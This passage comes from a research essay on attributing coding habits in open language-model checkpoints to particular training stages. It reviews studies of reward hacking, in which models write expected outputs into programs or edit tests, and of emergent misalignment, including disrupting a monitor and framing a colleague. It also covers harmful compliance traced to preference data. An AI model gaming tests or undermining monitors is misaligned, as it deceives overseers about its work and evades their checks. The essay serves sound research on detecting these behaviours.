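The change in the context gap has the same form, with coding prompts in place of the trained passages and plain prompts in place of the untrained ones. To attribute it to a stage's code data, a researcher has to assume that without those data the habit would have changed equally in both contexts. This is hard to believe when a stage bundles several changes together. The length limit in Olmo 3's Instruct-DPO, for example, applied to chat but not code, so any habit that depends on length could change differently in the two contexts, even if the coding examples taught the model nothing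 about it.

A closer comparison group makes parallel trends more plausible but narrows what the method can detect. Suppose AI2 had used a random half of a set of coding problems for reinforcement learning and held back the rest. The trends would very probably be parallel, and the method would show whether the model games the problems it trained on more than the others. But if the model learned to game tests in general, the rate would rise equally on both halves and the estimate would be zero. In practice, the leftover problems differ systematically from the training problems, because they include those the developers removed as too easy for the 7B Think model, where cheating would gain little.

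Banaei and colleagues measured this kind of spillover. Training on some arXiv papers raised the log-probability of similar papers that the model never saw by 0.042 per token, and training on a given paper added another 0.023 for that paper. Subtracting the gain on unseen papers leaves the 0.023, which is the right quantity for testing whether the model trained on a given paper but omits the larger part of the training's effect. Subtracting results on plain prompts can likewise remove part of the effect of code training if that training also changes how the model answers plain prompts.

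Step checkpoints allow a partial check on parallel trends, since the difference between the groups should hold steady until the treatment begins. In Banaei and colleagues' run, the effect stayed within 0.0011 of zero until the inserted document appeared. For a coding habit, the equivalent would be a context gap that stays flat for several checkpoints and then moves soon after code enters the data. But everything changes at once at the boundary between two stages, so even a flat gap beforehand would not show which component caused the later change.

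The method therefore works best for tracing coding habits within a single stage, when code enters the training data at a known step and little else changes. No released post-training stage is known to meet these conditions.

### Claims and the evidence they need

The claims in this table require increasingly strong evidence. The last claim does not depend on the one before it, because an experiment on one model can identify a cause in that model without showing that the cause is common.

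| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The habit is present at this checkpoint | Its rate on new prompts, with error bars and a judge checked against human labels |
| It is specific to coding contexts | Matched prompts without code |
| A later stage did not create it | A clear rate before that stage |
| It changed between these two checkpoints | The same test on both, with checks on ability, length and format |
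| This stage changed it in this run | Consecutive checkpoints, with merging and selection ruled out |
| This stage reliably changes it in this model | Several runs of the stage from the same predecessor |
| This kind of stage tends to change it | Similar results from different base models and independent pipelines |
| This component caused the change | Runs that differ only in that component, with several seeds for each version |

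## Experiments that separate the bundled changes

Released checkpoints also let outsiders run experiments. A researcher can load the checkpoint from before a stage, change one component of the stage, retrain, and see whether the habit still appears. For comparison, the researcher also needs to rerun the stage with the original data and settings. The developer's published model is a poor substitute for this rerun, because differences in hardware, software and undocumented settings could also change the habit.

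If the two reruns differ only in the chosen component, and the habit differs between them consistently over several seeds, that component must be the cause. Murray and colleagues ran this kind of comparison with Tülu 3's SFT data for two habits unrelated to code. Other experiments have varied the reward, the SFT data or the preference pairs, and some of them concern code directly.

### A coding habit that grows under random rewards

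Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with GRPO on one set of problems and varied only the reward. Before this training, the model wrote Python in 65 per cent of its answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. It could not run the code, so it also made up the output. The researchers call this "code reasoning" and detect it by searching the answers for the word "python".

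These are the results after 150 steps:

| What earned a reward | Answers with Python | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (starting model) | 65% | 49.4% |
| The correct answer | 47% | 78.2% |
| The starting model's most common answer | 72% | 76.4% |
| Any answer in the required box | 93% | 71.4% |
| A particular wrong answer | 86% | 73.6% |
| A coin toss | 82% | 65.0% |

When a coin toss decided the rewards, regardless of the answers, the share of responses containing Python rose by 17 percentage points and later reached 95.6 per cent. When correct answers were rewarded, the share also rose sharply at first, then declined as the model became better at solving problems in words.

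Accuracy improved even under random rewards because code reasoning suited this model. Its answers with Python were correct 60.9 per cent of the time and its other answers 28.0 per cent. (The paper also gives 35.0 per cent for the latter, but only 28.0 is consistent with the overall accuracy of 49.4.)

To test the link directly, Shao and colleagues rewarded the model for any answer containing the word "python". Within 20 steps, more than 99 per cent of its answers contained the word, and accuracy rose. When they rewarded boxed answers only if they contained no Python, the gain from rewarding boxed answers disappeared. Rewarding wrong answers under the same restriction still improved accuracy on MATH-500, so code reasoning explains only part of the improvement.

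Random rewards can amplify a habit only if the model already has it. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the OLMo 2 7B base model never wrote code in their answers before the training, and none of the rewards meaningfully changed how they reasoned.

The SFT version of OLMo 2 7B wrote Python in 98.0 per cent of its answers, compared with none of the base model's. This incidental comparison of two released checkpoints concerns unrequested code, one of the habits worth tracing. Murray and colleagues had linked Python in Tülu 3's mathematics answers to its SFT data, and OLMo 2's SFT data are a variant of Tülu 3's. But the base model solved only 9 per cent of the problems, so some of its answers may have been too poor to show any method.

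Answering with code also seems to have hurt the OLMo SFT model. The paper reports 21.0 per cent accuracy with code and 40.0 per cent without, but the second figure is based on only about ten answers. The training experiments provide better evidence. Rewarding boxed answers or wrong answers lowered the model's accuracy, but rewarding them only when they contained no Python raised it by 8.9 and 5.5 points respectively.

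### How clipping can favour a common habit

Random rewards might be expected to leave a habit where it was. A technical feature of GRPO called clipping could explain why they do not:

1. GRPO scores each answer against its group's average, as Olmo 3's training does. When rewards are random, an answer with code is as likely to score above the average as below it. The expected push on the habit is therefore zero.
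2. The algorithm then makes several updates using the same answers. After the first update, the model's probability for a given token, p, differs from the probability q that it had when it wrote the answer.
3. To prevent large jumps, GRPO maximises min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A). Here r is p/q, A is the answer's advantage, and clip keeps r between the two limits.
4. Once p is above (1 + ε)q, a positive advantage has no further effect, while a negative one still pushes p down. Once p is below (1 − ε)q, only a positive advantage still has an effect, and it pushes p up.
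5. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the model starts a Python block with a probability of 0.9. The lower limit is 0.72, but the upper one is 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping can cushion a fall in this token's probability but can't directly restrain a rise. For a token with a probability of 0.05, the limits are 0.04 and 0.06, so clipping works in both directions.
6. The next group of answers starts from the new probabilities, so a small bias towards the common choice can build up over many steps.

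The lower limits on rare alternatives partly offset this bias, so the net push may be small.

Shao and colleagues tested the explanation by removing clipping in three ways, for example by making only one update per group of answers. Over 650 steps, random rewards no longer reliably increased code reasoning or accuracy. But the runs without clipping varied widely with the seed, and some improved by chance, so a few runs can't confirm or rule out the explanation. The first version of the paper left the mechanism to future work, while the February 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation.

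*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, considers the question open. One rival explanation is that the test was in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data. Given the first 60 per cent of a MATH-500 problem, the model could reproduce the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. Another is that stronger models gain from random rewards whatever their family, and that the bias from clipping is too small to matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads probability across possible outputs.

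This dispute is mostly about accuracy. Memorised problems could explain a higher score, but they do not readily explain why the share of answers with Python rose when rewards were random. That rise is the important result for a study of habits, because it means a coding habit can grow during RLVR even if the reward doesn't favour it. For instance, if bare code became more common during Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, that would not show that it scored better on the tests.

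The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends a control run with meaningless rewards. That run should start from the checkpoint under study. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that two OLMo 2 checkpoints trained on identical answers with random rewards changed by different amounts.

### Cheating that SFT seeds and reinforcement learning amplifies

*Countdown-Code* varied the SFT data and kept the reinforcement learning the same. In its main task, the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model gets two Python files, one for the solution and one for the test, and can edit both. Training rewards it for passing the test, but the researchers can also check whether the expression is correct. If the test passes and the expression is wrong, the model has cheated.

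For SFT, they collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer. They kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test, as a developer with no other way to check them might do. About 1.2 per cent of these (roughly 190) were cheats.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separate the two stages:

| Training | Cheating on the Countdown task |
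|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without this SFT | The model did not learn to cheat |
| SFT with the cheats included | Near zero |
| The same SFT, then reinforcement learning | 96% |
| SFT with the cheats removed, then the same reinforcement learning | Near zero |

Frequent cheating in this model required both the contaminated SFT data and reinforcement learning. Someone with only the released checkpoints would see almost no cheating after SFT and 96 per cent after reinforcement learning, and would probably blame the reward. The run with clean data shows that the cheats in the SFT data were also necessary.

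The researchers also varied the amount of contamination, making 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the SFT examples cheats while keeping the total at 2,000. In all three small models they tested, cheating began latest with the 5 per cent share. Two of the models also ended with a lower cheating rate at that share, while the third, Llama 3.2 3B, reached about 80 per cent at every share.

They then tested whether the cheating transferred to HumanEval, whose programming problems played no part in this training. The rates below are shares of the solutions that passed the visible tests:

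- Qwen2.5-Coder-7B cheated in 4 per cent of these solutions before the training and 41 per cent after reinforcement learning.
- Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 3 to 38 per cent.
- Qwen3-8B was still at 3 per cent after SFT and reached 17 per cent after reinforcement learning.

The rise in Qwen3-8B is probably not sampling noise, since the 14-point difference would be more than three standard errors even with only 100 passing solutions at each checkpoint. The labels are less certain, because the language model's judgments of the solutions agreed only moderately to substantially with human labels.

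The largest rise, in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, is also the hardest to attribute to SFT, because this model was one of two out of eight that learned to cheat on the Countdown task from reinforcement learning alone. The contaminated examples may have sped up cheating that would have developed anyway.

The SFT examples showed how to interfere with the test, but on HumanEval the models cheated by writing expected results into their programs. This suggests that they had learned a more general tendency to game tests, though only within coding. The experiment has no matched task without code, so we can't tell whether the context gap grew.

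The effect also depends on the model. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated even after the contaminated SFT and reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 starts from the base version of that model, so the Qwen results are weak evidence that Tülu 3 would show the same pattern.

### Whether cheating on code spreads further

Emergent misalignment is misbehaviour that spreads well beyond the narrow task a model was trained on. Anthropic reported it in models that had learned to cheat in its coding environments, but outsiders can't inspect those models or their training. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open models and published the environments and checkpoints.

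In the version described earlier, the prompts explained the loopholes in the tests. In another version, the researchers trained the Olmo 3 base models on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts, that described the loopholes. They then gave the models a short round of SFT, followed by reinforcement learning on programming problems whose prompts didn't mention the loopholes. Both Olmo models learned to cheat with both seeds, while the two GPT-OSS models did not.

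They then gave the models six evaluations of wider misalignment. These are the shares of misaligned answers for the Olmo models:

| Evaluation | 7B, seed 1 | 7B, seed 2 | 32B, seed 1 | 32B, seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions from earlier work on emergent misalignment | 2.5% | 3.5% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Questions about alignment | 5.5% | 7.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Disrupting a monitor | 4% | 10% | 9% | 15% |
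| Framing a colleague | 65% | 39% | 25% | 15% |
| Average of all six | 12.8% | 10.0% | 6.3% | 5.7% |

The misbehaviour also appeared outside the programming problems, but most of it came from one scenario, about framing a colleague. Without that scenario, the averages for the 7B model would be 2.4 and 4.2 per cent. The seed also mattered a great deal. If each figure for that scenario comes from 100 answers, as the whole-number percentages suggest, the difference between 65 and 39 per cent is almost four standard errors.

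The control in this experiment was the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed. The 7B model drifted slightly towards misalignment even in the control run, so the overall increase due to cheating was less clearly significant at 7B than at 32B, despite the higher rates at 7B. The increase in the colleague scenario was significant at both sizes.

The synthetic documents raised the 32B model's average misalignment before any reinforcement learning, so comparing the original base model with the final one would have overstated the effect of reinforcement learning.

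Golechha and colleagues measured cheating and misalignment at every saved checkpoint of one 7B run. The relation between the two was inconsistent across their experiments, and several models learned to cheat but showed little misalignment beyond that. In one 32B run, the model learned to cheat, its reward collapsed to almost zero, and it then learned to cheat again.

None of these results measure a context gap, because the six evaluations lack matched versions with and without coding cues. Outside researchers could create those versions and run them on the published checkpoints. *Conditional misalignment* found that fine-tuned models could look nearly harmless on ordinary questions and much worse with a coding template. The low rates on open questions here might also rise with such a template.

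### Tracing a habit to preference pairs

DPO data contain hundreds of thousands of pairs, so a researcher first has to find the ones that might have caused a behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, developed a method for finding such pairs and tested the ones it selected by repeating DPO. They traced harmful compliance, which was unrelated to code. After DPO, OLMo 2 7B sometimes complied with harmful requests that came with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It almost never complied without the instruction, and the SFT checkpoint almost never complied with or without it.

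The method compares activations, which are the numbers inside a model as it processes text. Let ā(x, y) be the average activation over response y to prompt x in the SFT model. The change in behaviour and the lesson in a preference pair then each become a vector:

v = ā(x, new response) − ā(x, old response)

d = ā(x′, preferred response) − ā(x′, rejected response)

The researchers averaged v over 150 prompts that showed the behaviour, then ranked all 378,341 preference pairs by the cosine similarity between v and d. A high similarity means the pair pushes the model in the direction its behaviour changed. In many of the top pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

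They next removed the top 30,000 pairs, or swapped the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs, and ran DPO again from the SFT checkpoint. The model trained on the original data complied in 7.63 per cent of answers to 120 test prompts.

| Change to 30,000 pairs | Pairs chosen by the method | Pairs chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 2.86% | 6.67% |
| Responses swapped | 1.66% | 4.96% |

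Xiao and Aranguri report that removing the selected preference pairs reduced compliance by 63 per cent and that swapping them reduced it by 78 per cent. The 78 per cent figure overstates the effect of selecting those pairs, because swapping random pairs also reduced compliance by about a third. Compared with that control, swapping the selected pairs reduced compliance by about two-thirds. Random swapping lowered school mathematics scores by about as much as swapping the selected pairs did, so it probably weakened the preference training in general.

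The random removals also give a rough idea of how much repeated runs vary. Removing 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 random pairs left rates of 6.78, 8.18 and 6.67 per cent. These rates differ by more than the published error bars of about half a point because the error bars cover only the choice of prompts, not the training seed. The 2.86 per cent rate is still far below all three.

The preferred and rejected responses came from 20 language models. Removing every pair from the four models most over-represented among the suspicious pairs lowered compliance to 2.33 per cent. Compliance fell to 1.17 per cent when the researchers instead chose the four models using a variant that scores each pair by its best match among the 150 prompts. These results are less specific evidence about individual pairs, but they show that the choice of models can matter. Olmo 3's Think-DPO would need a different test because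 all its preferred responses come from one model.

To apply the method to bare code, a researcher could take coding prompts where the DPO checkpoint leaves out the introduction and the SFT checkpoint includes it. The checkpoints' own responses might also differ in length or in the code itself, and v would capture those differences too. Computing v from two copies of the same program, one with an introduction and one without, would isolate the introduction better. Averaging over only the opening tokens would also keep a long program from outweighing a short introduction.

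The researcher should then test the retrained models on both coding and plain prompts. If removing the top pairs restores introductions in both, the pairs taught the model to be brief in general, whereas if it restores them only for code, the pairs taught a coding habit. Missing introductions are easy to find with a text search, so the researcher should also try removing the pairs a search finds and check whether the more complicated method does better.

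Xiao and Aranguri estimate that ranking the pairs takes 12 hours on one H100 GPU and costs about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language-model judge. Each test of the ranking still requires another DPO run. They have not tested the method on SFT or reinforcement learning.

### What it takes to repeat an official stage

Banaei and colleagues did the most complete public rerun, repeating the midtraining and all the post-training of the 1B OLMo 2 model. They ran midtraining on 16 A100 processors, whereas AI2 appears to have used 256 processors. SFT and DPO each needed eight, and reinforcement learning needed up to 16. Repeating the original pretraining on 4 trillion tokens was beyond the team's budget. A university group can therefore repeat the later training stages of a small model, but not the whole pipeline.

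Their account also shows why the unchanged rerun matters. They followed AI2's published code closely and still found several differences:

- Their SFT averaged the loss over tokens, while AI2's logged run summed it.
- AI2's SFT run started from a checkpoint that is not public.
- The names of AI2's reinforcement-learning runs give learning rates of 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 9 × 10⁻⁷, but the published commands use 5 × 10⁻⁷.

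They put both their altered midtrained model and AI2's unaltered one through the same post-training, with identical data, order and seeds. Comparing their altered model with AI2's finished one would have mixed differences in post-training with the effect of the documents they had added.

This pipeline is less suited to studying code rewards because its reinforcement learning has no coding prompts. A researcher could add them and use the pipeline as an inexpensive pilot, but a 1B model may solve too few problems to show clearly when it uses a shortcut instead of a real solution. The experiment also measured document probabilities rather than behaviour, so it does not show how much a coding habit would vary between reruns.

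### The missing experiment for Olmo 3

No published experiment seems to have tested whether the coding prompts in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning cause a coding-specific habit. The 7B Think model is the natural place to start because its DPO checkpoint, training prompts and code are public.

The basic experiment compares two versions of the model's reinforcement learning, one with the coding prompts and one without. Both should start from the DPO checkpoint and run for the same number of steps with the same batch size. The version without code would need more prompts from the other subjects to fill its batches. These should be new prompts of similar difficulty, because repeating the old ones would introduce a second difference between the runs.

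Another version could keep the coding prompts but shuffle the test scores among the answers in each group. This preserves the number and size of the rewards but breaks their link to the programs that earned them. It would play the same role as the coin toss in Shao and colleagues' study. In the table, the context gaps for test-gaming at the end of training are invented:

| Version | Coding prompts | Scores for the programs | Average context gap |
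|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Included | From the tests | 9 points |
| Shuffled | Included | The same scores, shuffled within each group | 6 points |
| No code | Replaced | None | 4 points |

Here the coding prompts add 5 points to the gap. Only 3 of those depend on which programs passed the tests, and the other 2 would come from training on code with uninformative rewards.

Several seeds per version are essential. If the gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, including the noise from the prompts, five runs per version give a difference with a standard error of

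3 × √(2/5) ≈ 1.9 points

The 95 per cent interval would extend about 4.4 points on either side of the estimate, so the experiment could not reliably detect the 3-point effect in the example. With ten runs per version, the interval would extend about 2.8 points. A group that can do only two or three runs per version would probably detect only large effects.

One version gets no coding practice, so the versions will also differ in ability. The comparison should therefore use only problems that all of them can solve. The researchers should save checkpoints throughout training, and choose the main behaviour and the final step before looking at any results.

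This experiment would measure the effect of the coding prompts when reinforcement learning starts from one particular DPO checkpoint. If the tendency to game tests came from a few examples in the SFT data, as in *Countdown-Code*, removing the coding prompts might stop it from growing but wouldn't show where it began. To test that, researchers would need to repeat SFT without the suspect examples, then run DPO and the same reinforcement learning.

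Researchers can first sample the existing DPO checkpoint several thousand times on problems with visible tests, which takes much less compute than new training runs. If some of the sampled programs already game the tests, the researchers can search the earlier training data for similar examples before starting any new runs.
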